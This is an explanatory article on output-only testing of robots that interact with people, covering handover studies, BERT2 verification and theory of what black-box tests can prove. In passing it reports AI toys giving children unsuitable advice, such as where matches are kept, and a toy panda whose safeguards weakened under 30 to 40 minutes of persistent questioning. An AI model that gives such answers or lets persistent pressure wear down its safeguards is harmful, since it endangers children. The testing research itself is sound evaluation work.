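# Output-only testing of robots that interact with people

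## Testing a robot by what it does with people

An output-only test assesses a system from its inputs and outputs, without looking at its internal workings. Software engineers usually call this black-box testing. A robot's inputs are whatever its sensors can detect, such as a spoken request, a hand on a cup or the light in a room. Its outputs are its movements, sounds and displays. The system under test is the whole robot, including its hardware and software. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the test and draws a conclusion from it.

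Output-only testing is fairly simple for an ordinary program. A tester writes down an input and the expected result, runs the program and compares. If something looks odd, the tester runs it again. A robot that hands objects to people, or talks with them, takes much of its input from a person who is watching it and reacting to it, and the tester can't return that person to their earlier state to repeat a trial. A series of passed trials is therefore harder to interpret for such a robot than for a program that sorts a list.

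### Degrees of access

White-box access is full access to a system's internals, which for conventional software means the source code. For a learned system, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the values computed as the model runs) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result). The paper distinguishes this from "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test findings.

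Grey-box access is partial knowledge of a system's internals. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stores its users' preferences and instructions as plain-text notes, which anyone with access to the files can read and edit. An evaluator who could read those notes, but not the weights of the model that uses them, would have grey-box access.

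*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places levels of access on a range, with stronger access bringing an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It argues that black-box access is the least any auditor should have, partly because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. A handover robot lacks most of that advantage because every query needs a person to take the object.

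In software engineering, "black-box" also has a narrower sense, which refers to how testers design their test cases. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for tests that engineers derive from a system's specified or visible behaviour instead of from its code. A manufacturer's own staff can write such tests even if they have access to the source code. Output-only testing overlaps with this kind of testing but differs from it because it depends on what the evaluator can see.

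Chur and colleagues give the best recent picture of how researchers test robots. They mapped 247 papers on robotics testing onto the international standards for software testing. Among test design techniques, 47 papers cover black-box methods and 2 cover white-box methods. Another 41 papers cover field-based testing, in which the robot runs in its intended setting or developers replay data from that setting. By test environment, 43 papers deal with simulation and 13 with physical robots. Much of the testing is ad hoc, and it tends to come late, when the whole robot is running and a failure is hard to trace to one component.

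These counts cover published papers, so they are little evidence of what companies do in private. The sample also isn't clean, because the team added 49 papers by hand, especially on topics that its database search had missed, but the gap between 47 and 2 is still wide.

### Why outputs are often all there is

Some evaluators simply buy the product. Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that testers from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, interacted with three AI toys, including a small robot called Miko 3, and judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, the consumer group PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, its second year of testing such toys.

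Makers also keep their software private. Reporters for WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* bought AI toys and relied on the manufacturers for information about what was inside. The box of the Alilo, a talking rabbit, names a model from OpenAI. Engineers at Miko's parent company said that a different robot, the Miko Mini, runs on a model they designed. Chatting with a toy is a poor way to check either statement.

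Full access to a system may not help much if the system is a learned one. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot trained to hand over a box. Its control model has about 3 billion parameters, and the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations with eight people. The team has access to every parameter, but none of them is a rule for when to let go. To find out what the robot had learned, the researchers had people pull on the box. In one trial the robot held on through two pulls of 3.8 newtons, each lasting about 0.2 seconds, and opened its hands when the person kept up the same force for about 1.5 seconds. The researchers inferred from the recorded forces and hand movements, much as an outsider would have to, that the release depends on how long a pull lasts as well as how strong it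 is.

### What a person adds to the test

In a handover, the person's actions are part of the input, so one fixed rule can produce quite different interactions. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had their robot open its gripper at a pull of 3 newtons, or ten seconds after asking the person to take the object. Sixty-eight people with no experience of the robot took objects from it. Some pulled at once and had the object within three seconds. Others held it cautiously and pulled harder only when the gripper stayed shut. A third group never pulled hard enough to trigger the release and held on until the timer opened the gripper, and some of them told the robot aloud to let go.

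People also change their behavior over repeated interactions. Over the eight handovers that each participant had with this robot, 48 of the 68 changed how they pulled or whether they used one hand or two. Of these, 27 switched between pulling and not pulling at all. Practice is a natural explanation, but the robot's scripted failures and its explanations of them, which varied from round to round, could also have contributed.

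Some of the variation comes from how the robot moves. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) had 24 people take a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. In one condition the arm moved first; in another it waited until the person's hand had moved one centimetre. When the arm moved first, people began reaching earlier, finished the reach in less time and followed a straighter path. The task was artificial (participants used a hand-held grabber with a virtual magnet at its tip), so the size of the effect may not carry over to a kitchen. Still, the result means that an engineer who changes the arm's motion and reruns a test also changes the human input.

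People can cover up a robot's mistakes by catching an object that it releases too soon. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) blindfolded their 12 receivers to limit this, and shuffled the order of objects and control methods to reduce the effect of learning. The blindfold isolates the robot's release decision, but it also makes the receivers unlike most people who will take a cup from a robot. Li and colleagues point out that some users, such as a mechanic lying under a vehicle, cannot see the object either.

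Even with these precautions, a trial cannot be repeated exactly. The person has met the robot one more time, and the hardware drifts. For example, while collecting demonstrations, Marra and colleagues paused after every five episodes to rest the touch sensors and recalibrate the force estimates.

In *Stochastic Model-based Testing for Human-Robot Interaction*, Siami Namin, Millet and Sridharan describe an early version of the problem. They model an interaction as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability attached to each move between them. In their example, a robot watches over an elderly resident who is sitting upright in a chair and reaches for something. The resident ends up in another safe position with probability 0.6 and in an unsafe one with probability 0.1, and nothing changes with probability 0.3. Testers may not know these probabilities in advance, and the probabilities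 shift as the interaction goes on, so a typical test case may not stay typical. Siami Namin and colleagues would therefore replace "passed" with "probably-approximately passed". Their paper is a two-page outline without results.

### Four sources of uncertainty

When an evaluator runs what looks like the same trial twice and gets different results, the difference can come from the person, the surroundings, randomness in the robot, or hidden state.

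The person might not follow the script. In one trial by Marra and colleagues, the robot was supposed to keep hold of the box during short tugs. The participant pulled for about two seconds, roughly as someone who really wanted the box would. The robot let go, and the trial was recorded as a failure.

The surroundings are everything outside the robot and the person, including the lighting, the floor and the object being handed over. Li and colleagues tested a common rule in which the robot opens its gripper once the person has taken most of the object's weight. The robot often released light objects before the person had a firm grip and sometimes failed to release heavy ones at all, so a test with only a toothbrush would have missed the second problem.

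Randomness in the robot is a newer practical concern. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that such a model represents a range of possible actions and draws one from it, so the same image and instruction can lead to different behaviour. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this randomness in a related kind of model, which predicts images of the outcome along with each action. They ran 24 simulated household tasks, with no people involved, in 30 fixed scenes each. They repeated each scene 16 times and changed only the seed that sets the random draws. The robot succeeded on the first run in 64.3% of scenes, and at least once in 16 runs in 77.4%. For setting up a coffee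 mug, the figures were 20.0% and 63.3%.

Hidden state is anything inside the system that affects its behaviour but that the evaluator cannot see. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* describes an example that PIRG found in a toy panda with long-term memory. The toy's safeguards weakened after 30 to 40 minutes of persistent questioning, and switching it off and on again did not restore them. An older sibling's conversation could therefore change how the panda behaves with a younger child later, with no visible sign of the change.

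These causes can be very hard to distinguish from outputs alone. A producer at WSB-TV asked the Alilo rabbit where to find matches in the house, and the toy declined to help. When a reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, it suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove. The speaker was different, and the wording may have been too. The model may also have drawn a different answer at random, or something earlier in the conversation may have weakened its safeguards. Two answers are not enough to determine what caused the difference. The distinction matters because repeating a trial helps measure randomness, but the repetitions can themselves affect the answers if the robot carries something over from one trial to the next.

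### The BERT2 handover

In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) tested the control program of BERT2, a robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The program is a state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by explicit rules.

The sequence begins with the arm in its starting position and the gripper open. The robot waits for a start signal from the person. It then moves its hand to the object, closes the gripper, carries the object towards the person and signals that the handover is starting. It waits for a signal that the person is ready and reads its sensors. If all three release conditions hold, the gripper opens. Otherwise, the sequence ends with the object still in the robot's hand. The sequence also ends if either wait or the sensor reading exceeds its time limit.

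The release conditions are gaze, pressure and location. Gaze means that the person's head is turned towards the object (the system tracks the head, not the eyes). Pressure means that the person and the robot are both holding the object. Location means that the person's hand is close to it.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues drew up five requirements, partly from ISO 13482:2014, a safety standard for personal care robots, and partly from what the robot was supposed to do:

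1. If the robot senses gaze, pressure and location as correct, it releases the object.
2. If it senses any of the three as incorrect, it does not release the object.
3. It makes a decision within a set time.
4. It always does one of three things: time out, decide to release, or decide not to release.
5. It does not close its gripper when the person is too close. In the tests, "too close" meant a hand within 5 centimetres of the robot's.

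BERT2 is an old and simple system by the standards of 2026. Its handover program has 209 statements of Python, while the robot of Marra and colleagues has billions of parameters. Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested BERT2 in simulation, with a floating head and hand for a person and with sensors that the simulation treated as perfect. BERT2 is a useful example because its internals are public, so we can compare what the program does with what an outsider would see. The automatic checks that Araiza-Illan and colleagues used could read values inside the robot's code as well as positions in the simulated scene, so they were not testing as outsiders.

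An evaluator who watches a physical BERT2 without that access can't tell why the gripper stays shut when the person looks at the object, takes hold of it and waits. The gaze sensor may have misread the angle of the head, in which case the program was right to keep hold under requirement 2. The readings may have arrived too late and the program timed out, which requirement 4 allows. Or all three readings may have been correct and the program has a bug, which would break requirement 1. Requirements 1 and 2 concern what the robot senses, which the evaluator can't observe by watching the person and the gripper.

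## Which requirements outputs can prove or disprove

Outputs can prove some of the five BERT2 requirements but not others. One run can prove that the robot is able to release an object, but no number of runs can prove that it will never close its gripper on a hand. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) work out in general which requirements a tester can prove or disprove from outputs alone.

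### Obligations and prohibitions

Torabi Dashti and Basin describe a system only by the behaviours it can show. In their simplest model, a behaviour is an input paired with an output, and a system is a set of such pairs. If two pairs share an input, the system may give either output. For a handover robot, we can treat one whole run as a behaviour, with everything the person did as the input and everything the robot did in response as the output.

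Systems form a partial order in which system A refines system B, written A ⪯ B, if B can show every behaviour that A can. For example, a robot that hands over cups refines one that hands over cups in the same way and also hands over plates. An empty system with no behaviours is at the bottom of the order, and a "chaos" system that can show every behaviour is at the top. The chaos system is a theoretical tool for working out what a tester can't rule out.

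A requirement is the set of systems that satisfy it. Two types matter most:

- An **obligation** requires a system to be able to show some behaviour. If a system satisfies it, so does every system that can do more.
- A **prohibition** requires a system never to show some behaviour. If a system satisfies it, so does every system that does less.

"BERT2 can release an object" is an obligation, so teaching the robot to wave as well can't violate it. An unplugged robot would satisfy a prohibition such as "BERT2 never closes its gripper near a hand."

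A requirement's wording doesn't determine whether it is an obligation or a prohibition. A rule against doing nothing sounds like a prohibition, but it is an obligation, because every system except the empty one satisfies it. Only a trivial requirement, one satisfied by every system or by none, can be both. If any system satisfies a requirement of both types, then so does the chaos system, which can do everything, because adding behavior can't violate an obligation. Every other system then satisfies it too, because removing behavior can't violate a prohibition.

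Many practical requirements combine the two types. "For each request, the robot gives exactly one response" requires the robot to respond and forbids a second, different response. A tester can catch a system that gives two different responses to a request, but not one whose only fault is failing to respond.

Some requirements don't split this way. Torabi Dashti and Basin give a simplified privacy rule, under which every output must be possible for at least two different inputs, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. A household robot might need to meet such a rule if its greeting could reveal which resident is at home. Adding one behaviour can break the rule, and adding another can repair it. Black-box tests can't demonstrate that any system violates this rule, because an input the tester hasn't tried might produce the same output.

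### What an observation rules out

A test observation is a sample of what the system does. Any system that can do the same things and more could have produced the same sample. Without other information, a tester can therefore conclude only that the system under test is one of those that could have produced it. Torabi Dashti and Basin call this the indistinguishability condition. The chaos system, which can behave in any way, is always among the candidates.

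Suppose BERT2 keeps its gripper shut throughout a trial. The chaos system could have done the same, and it can also release objects, so the trial doesn't refute the claim that BERT2 can release an object. But if the gripper closes on someone's hand, every system that could have produced that run violates the prohibition, so the trial refutes the claim that BERT2 satisfies it.

The first of the two main theorems is that only prohibitions are refutable. A requirement is refutable if every system that violates it could produce an observation that proves the violation. Suppose we remove some behaviours from a system that satisfies a refutable requirement. If the smaller system violated the requirement, it could produce an observation that proves the violation. But the original system could produce the same observation, so it would violate the requirement too, which contradicts the assumption.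 The smaller system must therefore satisfy the requirement, and a requirement that survives every removal of behaviours is a prohibition.

The second theorem, which mirrors the first, is that only obligations are verifiable. If an observation proves that a system satisfies a requirement, any system with all the same behaviours and more could have produced that observation, so it must satisfy the requirement too.

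Neither proof depends on the number of tests. Even a tester who had seen everything a robot can do could not know this, because the tester could not rule out a second response to the same input that the robot had never used. The theorems concern certainty, but statistical tests can support claims about how often something happens, with a margin of error. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory does not cover such claims.

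### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers often quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He reached this conclusion in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) by counting inputs. His university's computer had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

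This argument would fail for a machine with ten possible inputs, since a tester could try all ten. Torabi Dashti and Basin's argument would still hold, because the machine might respond differently the next time. They adapt the remark to say that testing can show that a behaviour is present but never that it is absent, even with infinitely many tests.

Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true if a bug is a forbidden behaviour. If a bug is a missing behaviour, tests can show that it is absent but never that it is present. Torabi Dashti and Basin illustrate this with a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy that must be able to answer "ask again later". Seeing that answer once proves that the toy meets the requirement, but a hundred shakes without it don't prove that the toy fails.

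Dijkstra's remedy, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), was to use the program's structure, rather than treat it as a black box, to reason that if certain cases work, all the others must. This is practical for a short program like BERT2's but much harder for a learned model.

### Finite runs and deadlines

The theorems assume that a tester can observe anything the system does, including runs that never end. Because real trials have to stop, some prohibitions are impossible to disprove in practice.

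Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirements on individual runs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens (Alpern and Schneider, *Defining Liveness*, 1985). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is a combination of the two. The difference matters for testing because the beginning of a run can show that the run violates a safety property, but never that it violates a liveness property (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*).

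"The robot eventually lets go" is a liveness property. Formally, requiring it of every run prohibits runs in which the robot holds on forever. But nobody can watch such a run to its end, and a robot that has held on for an hour might still let go in the next second.

Adding a deadline makes an "eventually" requirement possible to disprove. If the robot must let go within three seconds, a tester can show a violation by observing that it is still holding on just after three seconds. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that a response required within a set time has many characteristics of a safety property, because time keeps advancing. The deadline has to be part of the requirement. If the robot is only required to let go eventually and the tester stops watching after three seconds, a robot that would have let go after four has not violated the requirement.

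Limited precision causes a related problem. Torabi Dashti and Basin consider a rule that an output must be strictly less than √2. A system that outputs exactly √2 breaks the rule, but measuring the output to any finite number of decimal places cannot show this. If the rule is "at most √2", every violation exceeds the limit by some margin, so a precise enough measurement will reveal it. A tester should therefore prefer "the hand is at least 5 centimetres away" to "the hand is more than 5 centimetres away", although in a real laboratory camera error will matter far more.

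### Sorting the five handover requirements

Araiza-Illan and colleagues could read BERT2's sensor values and decisions in their simulation, so we can first sort the requirements in their original wording. They checked each run with monitors, small programs that detect a triggering event and then report a pass or failure. They also used a model checker, a program that explores the possible paths through a simplified model of the robot and the person.

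**Requirement 1** (release the object if gaze, pressure and location are sensed as correct) can be interpreted in two ways. As a rule for every run, it is a liveness property unless it has a deadline. The monitor allowed three seconds, so a single run in which the robot took longer would disprove it. For the model checker, however, Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote the requirement as a possibility, which says only that there is some run in which gaze, pressure and location are all sensed as correct and the robot releases the object. This version is an obligation, and one such run proves it.

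Their results show why failed attempts can't refute an obligation. In 100 simulated runs with randomly chosen human actions, and 100 more in which the person always started the robot properly, the robot never reached the part of its program that opens the gripper. Someone who watched all 200 runs might well have concluded that BERT2 couldn't let go. The team then derived four more runs from the model checker's paths, and in those the robot released the object three times.

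**Requirement 2** prohibits releasing it if any of the three is sensed as incorrect, so one such release would disprove the requirement. All 121 runs that triggered the monitor passed, which supports the requirement but does not prove it. Each pass also covers only a limited time, because the monitor reported success after two seconds without a release.

The model-checking version of requirement 2 is much weaker than the English version. It requires only one run in which a reading is incorrect and the robot keeps hold of the object. A robot that dropped the object in 99 out of 100 runs with an incorrect reading would satisfy it. The model checker's result of "true" therefore doesn't show that the modelled robot always keeps hold when it should.

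**Requirement 3** (make a decision within a set time) already has a deadline, so a single late decision disproves it, but no number of on-time decisions can prove it.

**Requirement 4** (always time out, decide to release, or decide not to release) has no deadline, so a finite run can't refute it. In two of the 100 runs in each random set, the simulated person started the robot so late that the run ended before the monitor could reach a verdict. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest running the simulation for longer, forcing a verdict at the end, or dismissing such cases as trivial. A longer run would settle these cases, but a stuck robot would still look the same as a slow one. With a deadline, requirement 4 becomes almost the same as requirement 3.

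**Requirement 5** (do not close the gripper when the person is too close) is a prohibition that concerns only physical events, so a single run can disprove it. The robot passed in all 143 runs that triggered the check, but this does not prove the requirement. The check is also narrower than the requirement. It measures the distance between the centres of the two hands when the program commands the gripper to close, so it could miss an outstretched fingertip or a hand that arrives while the gripper is already moving.

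A robot that never moves would satisfy requirements 2 and 5. The possibility reading of requirement 1 excludes such a robot, so a test plan should include at least one obligation alongside the prohibitions.

### Rewriting "senses" and "decides"

Requirements 1 to 4 name events inside the robot, so an outsider has to replace them with things that a camera or a force gauge can record, as in this possible version:

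| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What one run can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as an ability | The robot can release an object to a person who is ready. | Prove it |
| 1, as a rule | If the person's head faces the object, both are holding it and the person's hand is near it, the gripper opens within 3 seconds. | Refute it |
| 2 | The gripper never opens while the person is looking away, is not holding the object or has no hand near it. | Refute it |
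| 3 | Within a set time of the person's ready signal, the gripper opens or the robot shows that the handover is over. | Refute it |
| 4 | The same as 3, once it has a deadline. | Refute it |
| 5 | The gripper never starts or continues to close while a hand is less than 5 centimetres away. | Refute it |

Some of these versions need changes to the robot. The gripper stays shut both when the robot decides not to release and when it makes no decision, so an observer can't distinguish the two. Requirement 3 can be tested from outside only if the robot visibly marks the end of the handover, perhaps by withdrawing its arm. Without such a sign, requirement 4 would naturally be reworded to say that the gripper either opens or stays shut, which is true of every robot.

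The new versions are also stricter. The original requirement 1 covers only how the program responds to its sensor readings, while the new one also covers the sensors. If the gripper stays shut because the sensors misread the person's gaze, the robot violates the new requirement but not the original.

Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose the gaze sensor wrongly reports that the person is looking away, but a bug makes the program ignore gaze. The gripper opens while the person is looking, so the outsider records a pass even though the robot has violated the original requirement 2. This could not happen in the tests by Araiza-Illan and colleagues because their simulated sensors were perfect.

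The outsider's version of the requirement is arguably better for someone deciding whether to buy the robot, since a person whose cup falls doesn't care which component failed, but an engineer who has to repair the robot needs the original.

### If the robot is known to be deterministic

In ordinary software testing, if a database returns the wrong telephone number for a client, engineers say that it has failed its obligation to provide the right one. Torabi Dashti and Basin explain that this does not contradict the first theorem, because it relies on the outside knowledge of the engineers, who assume that the program is deterministic (it never gives two different outputs for one input) and total (it always gives some output). Under these assumptions, a database that returns the wrong number for a client will never return the right one.

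The assumptions make sense for only some machines. A coffee machine that takes a coin and gives no coffee has failed, but a slot machine that takes a coin and doesn't pay out has not, even if it is required to be able to pay out.

Determinism prohibits different outputs for the same input, and tests can't verify a prohibition. A tester can normally refute determinism by giving the same input twice and getting different outputs. This is difficult when a person is part of the test, because the person may not repeat the input exactly. A robot that releases a cup on Monday and holds on to it on Tuesday may be deterministic and have responded to a slightly different pull.

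Even if a tester knows that a handover robot is deterministic, one failed trial shows only that the robot never releases the object in response to exactly that sequence of movements and forces, starting from the same internal state. No person will ever repeat the sequence exactly, so to conclude anything about the next person, the tester also has to assume that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Torabi Dashti and Basin mention such uniformity assumptions, which testers use to generalise from a few inputs to a large group of them.

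Whether a learned robot is deterministic depends on its design. Of the two vision-language-action models used in *SentryVLA* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT computes a single action for a given observation, while π0 starts from random noise. A person watching the arm would struggle to tell which kind of model was in control.

If a model is nondeterministic, a single failure is weak evidence that it can't do a task. *TapSampling* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model called VPP on simulated sequences of five subtasks. When VPP failed a subtask, the researchers reset the scene and let it try again. With one retry, it completed 39.5% of the subtasks it had failed. A tester who assumed that VPP was deterministic would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do those subtasks.

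A developer can treat the randomness as one more input. *Retriever* (2026) describes a random policy as a fixed function of the robot's internal state and a noise value, a = f(z, ε). If the developer records the noise, the robot's choice is repeatable. If a model runs on another company's servers and gives varying answers to the same prompt, the developer has to record the answers instead of the noise. An outsider doesn't have the recorded noise or the recorded answers.

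Simulating the person doesn't guarantee repeatability either. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated identical scenes with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. The paths of the simulated road users deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres. The team considered 1 centimetre acceptable, and reached it only by keeping the computer's load at 75% or less and stopping each run at the first collision. One likely cause is the way a computer divides work among its processors, which can change the order of calculations from run to run. Variation of 59 centimetres in a simulated handover would be far too large for testing the 5-centimetre limit in requirement 5.

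A weaker assumption for systems known to be random is the "complete test assumption", that running a test some number n of times reveals every behaviour the system has for that input. This is reasonable if the system chooses fairly among its options, as by tossing a coin. The retries in the study by Zhao and colleagues give it some support. The model completed an average of 4.39 subtasks out of five without retries, 4.61 with one retry and 4.72 with three, and a fourth retry made no difference. This support is limited because an average can level off while rare behaviours remain unseen, and because the simulator restored the scene exactly before each retry.

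### If the number of internal states is known

Knowing in advance all the possible inputs and an upper limit on the number of internal states would help a tester even more. Xie and Dang note in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* that tests can then recover a machine's entire structure, or at least an equivalent one. The machine must also be deterministic and have a reset that always returns it to its starting state.

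The tester resets the machine, enters a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. If two sequences leave the machine in different states, some further inputs will produce different outputs from those states. A limit on the number of states also limits how long those further inputs need to be. A finite set of tests is then enough to reconstruct the machine, and the tester can check the reconstruction against any requirement, including prohibitions.

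Without some limit on how a machine might behave, no finite set of tests can prove it correct. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that a machine can behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and then do something different on the next one. It might work like a combination lock, which behaves the same way until someone enters the right sequence.

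Even with a limit, testing can take an enormous amount of time. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the time for a standard method as proportional to l² × n × p^(n − l + 1), where l is the number of states in the specification, n is the limit on the number of states in the real machine, and p is the number of possible inputs. BERT2's program has nine states. Suppose it has ten possible inputs and the real robot also stores one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the last person dropped the object. That could double the number of states to 18, which would make the last factor in the formula 10^10. At one second per input, that many inputs would take more than 300 years.

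Vaandrager and Melse say there is typically no sensible way to set a small limit on the number of states in a black box, since every extra yes-or-no variable can double that number. They propose assuming instead that every hidden state is within a few steps of a state the tester already knows how to reach. Some existing test methods catch every fault in the much larger class of machines that satisfy this assumption. But the tester still has to trust the assumption, and a combination lock with a long enough code would violate it.

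Testers can find violations of a requirement without first learning a full model of the system. In black-box checking, a program builds a provisional model from the outputs seen so far and searches it for a sequence of inputs that would break a requirement. It then tries that sequence on the real system. If the system misbehaves as predicted, the program has found a bug; if not, it corrects the model and continues. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 77 models of real network software and controllers. When the full model could be learned, the method found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed by an approach that checks only the finished model. On a set of difficult industrial benchmarks, where the full model could not be learned, it found 94% of the violations.

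All 77 models were deterministic machines with a fixed list of inputs. A robot controlled by a learned model is also a finite machine, because its computer has finite memory. But a single 32-bit number in that memory can take more than four billion values, and there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. The robot may also have no reset, as with PIRG's toy panda, and the person cannot be reset. The bounded-state assumption is therefore less plausible for a robot like this than determinism, which holds for some learned models.

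A tester who gives up both assumptions can still show that a robot violates a prohibition by finding a run that breaks it, but needs some idea of where to look. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that, to someone with no prior knowledge, "a robot can do anything", and treat every possible pattern of behaviour as equally likely. They prove that, on this premise, trying the riskiest situations first is no more efficient on average than trying the same situations in any other order.

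The premise that a robot is picked at random from all possible patterns of behaviour is hard to accept for a real product, because such a robot would almost never complete a handover. Engineers build handover robots from similar parts for similar purposes, and the robots tend to fail in similar ways, such as by letting go of light objects too early. A tester who concentrates on light objects and on hands near the gripper is using knowledge of these similar failures, which did not come from the outputs of the robot under test.

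## Supplying the human half of the test

To see how a handover robot fails, a tester needs a real or simulated person to take the object, and has to decide what that person will do. The behaviour can come from a program that picks actions at random, a formal model of the task, an algorithm that steers a simulated person towards actions likely to make the robot fail, a language model or real people. Simulation costs less than testing with real people and can't injure anyone, but it misses the things real people do that its designers didn't anticipate.

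### Random and model-based tests of BERT2

Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested BERT2 with coverage-driven verification, a method they borrowed from chip design. Coverage measures how much of the code, the requirements or the possible situations a set of tests has exercised. Engineers generate a batch of tests automatically, run them in a simulator, check the results and look for gaps in the coverage. They may need more tests to fill a gap, but a gap may also mean that the robot has a bug, that someone wrote a requirement badly or that the simulator can't produce the situation.

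The team generated the person's behaviour in three ways. Random tests combined, in any order, listed actions such as sending the start signal or looking at the object. Constrained random tests always started the robot properly and then continued at random.

For the model-based tests, the team built six linked state machines representing the robot, the steps of the task, the sensors, and the person's gaze, grip and hand position. A model checker searched for a path through them that met some condition, such as all three readings being correct and the robot releasing the object. Deleting the robot's moves from this path left a script for the person. In one script, the person sends the start signal, waits two seconds, waits for the robot to announce the handover and says that they are ready. Half a second later they look at the object and hold it, with their hand in the right place. The test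 generator picked the exact numbers at random, such as a head angle between 15 and 40 degrees.

This table gives the number of runs that triggered the check for each requirement:

| Requirement | 100 random runs | 100 constrained random runs | 4 model-based runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release if all readings are correct | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Keep hold if any reading is incorrect | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| 3. Decide in time | 33 | 87 | 4 |
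| 4. Time out, release or keep hold | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 5. Don't close the gripper near a hand | 46 | 93 | 4 |

No run failed a check, but the 200 random tests never ran the release code, so summarizing them as "no failures" would have been misleading. The four model-based tests triggered all five checks.

Starting the robot properly raised the number of runs in which it reached a decision from 33 to 87, but in all 87 at least one reading was wrong for a release, so the robot never let go of the object. If gaze, pressure and location had each been right half the time, independently of one another, about 11 of the 87 runs would have ended in a release, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly 1 in 100,000. The random scripts must therefore have produced a person who was ready to take the object in far fewer than one run in eight. This isn't surprising, since taking an object requires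 several actions at the right time, and a random list of actions seldom contains them all.

The random tests' one advantage was that only they produced the person whose late start left the check on requirement 4 unfinished. The model-based scripts couldn't include such a person because they came from a model in which people follow the procedure.

In a follow-up study, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) added requirements about speed and collisions and ran another 204 tests of the same three kinds. This time they found failures. The robot's hand exceeded the limit of 250 millimetres per second in every run. In 2 of the 46 random runs that triggered the check for requirement 5, the gripper closed when the person's hand was too close. That check passed in all 104 constrained and model-based runs, as it had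 throughout the first study.

The robot hit the person only once, at a speed above the limit, in one of the four model-based runs. The team designed those scripts to cover requirements 1 to 4, so finding the collision was partly luck. Still, a tester would have missed the collision by using only people who behaved randomly, and the closing gripper by using only well-behaved ones.

### What an outsider could have seen

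An output-only evaluator would have noticed the most important gap in the first study, which was that none of the random runs included a release. The evaluator wouldn't have known that a particular block of code had never run, but would have seen that its obvious physical effect was missing. Other untested code might have no such effect. For example, an outsider who didn't know about a routine for handling a broken sensor would have no reason to notice that it hadn't been tested.

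The late start would also have been visible, since a camera and a clock are enough to show when the person gave the signal and that the robot was still partway through the handover when the run ended.

An outsider would have found it harder to confirm that four tests triggered all five checks, because the checks for requirements 1 and 2 began when the program received certain sensor readings. The simulated sensors were perfect, so the outsider could have worked out the readings from the person's position, but this wouldn't work with real sensors. Without the readings, the outsider would have seen three releases, one refusal and a gripper that closed at a safe distance four times.

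An outsider would also have had trouble writing the model-based tests, because the team used the structure of the robot's code to build its model. Someone with only the instruction manual could probably write a decent model of BERT2's nine-step handover, but it would leave out anything the manual doesn't mention.

The follow-up study used another measure of coverage that suits an outsider better. It lists 33 combinations of what the person does (for example, never starting the robot, or looking at the object without holding it) and how the robot responds (releasing the object, keeping hold of it or timing out). Thirteen of these should never occur if the code is correct. An outsider could tick off most of the other 20 from video, although a robot that times out looks much like one that decides to keep hold.

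### Searching for varied failures

Some failures depend on a combination of the person's behaviour and the surroundings. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, imagines a robot that returns a pot to the stove after the user has poured out the boiling water. It performs well in a user study, where the sink is next to the stove. In a home where the sink and stove are far apart, the user forgets to empty the pot one day, and the robot drops it because the full pot is too heavy to hold at arm's length. A study with a few dozen people in one kitchen would probably miss this case.

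A search algorithm can look for such cases using only the robot's outputs, with the result of each test determining the next one. Looking for the single worst case is the simplest approach, but it is often useless. If the user steers a robot arm by joystick, for example, the worst case is likely to be a user who always pushes the wrong way.

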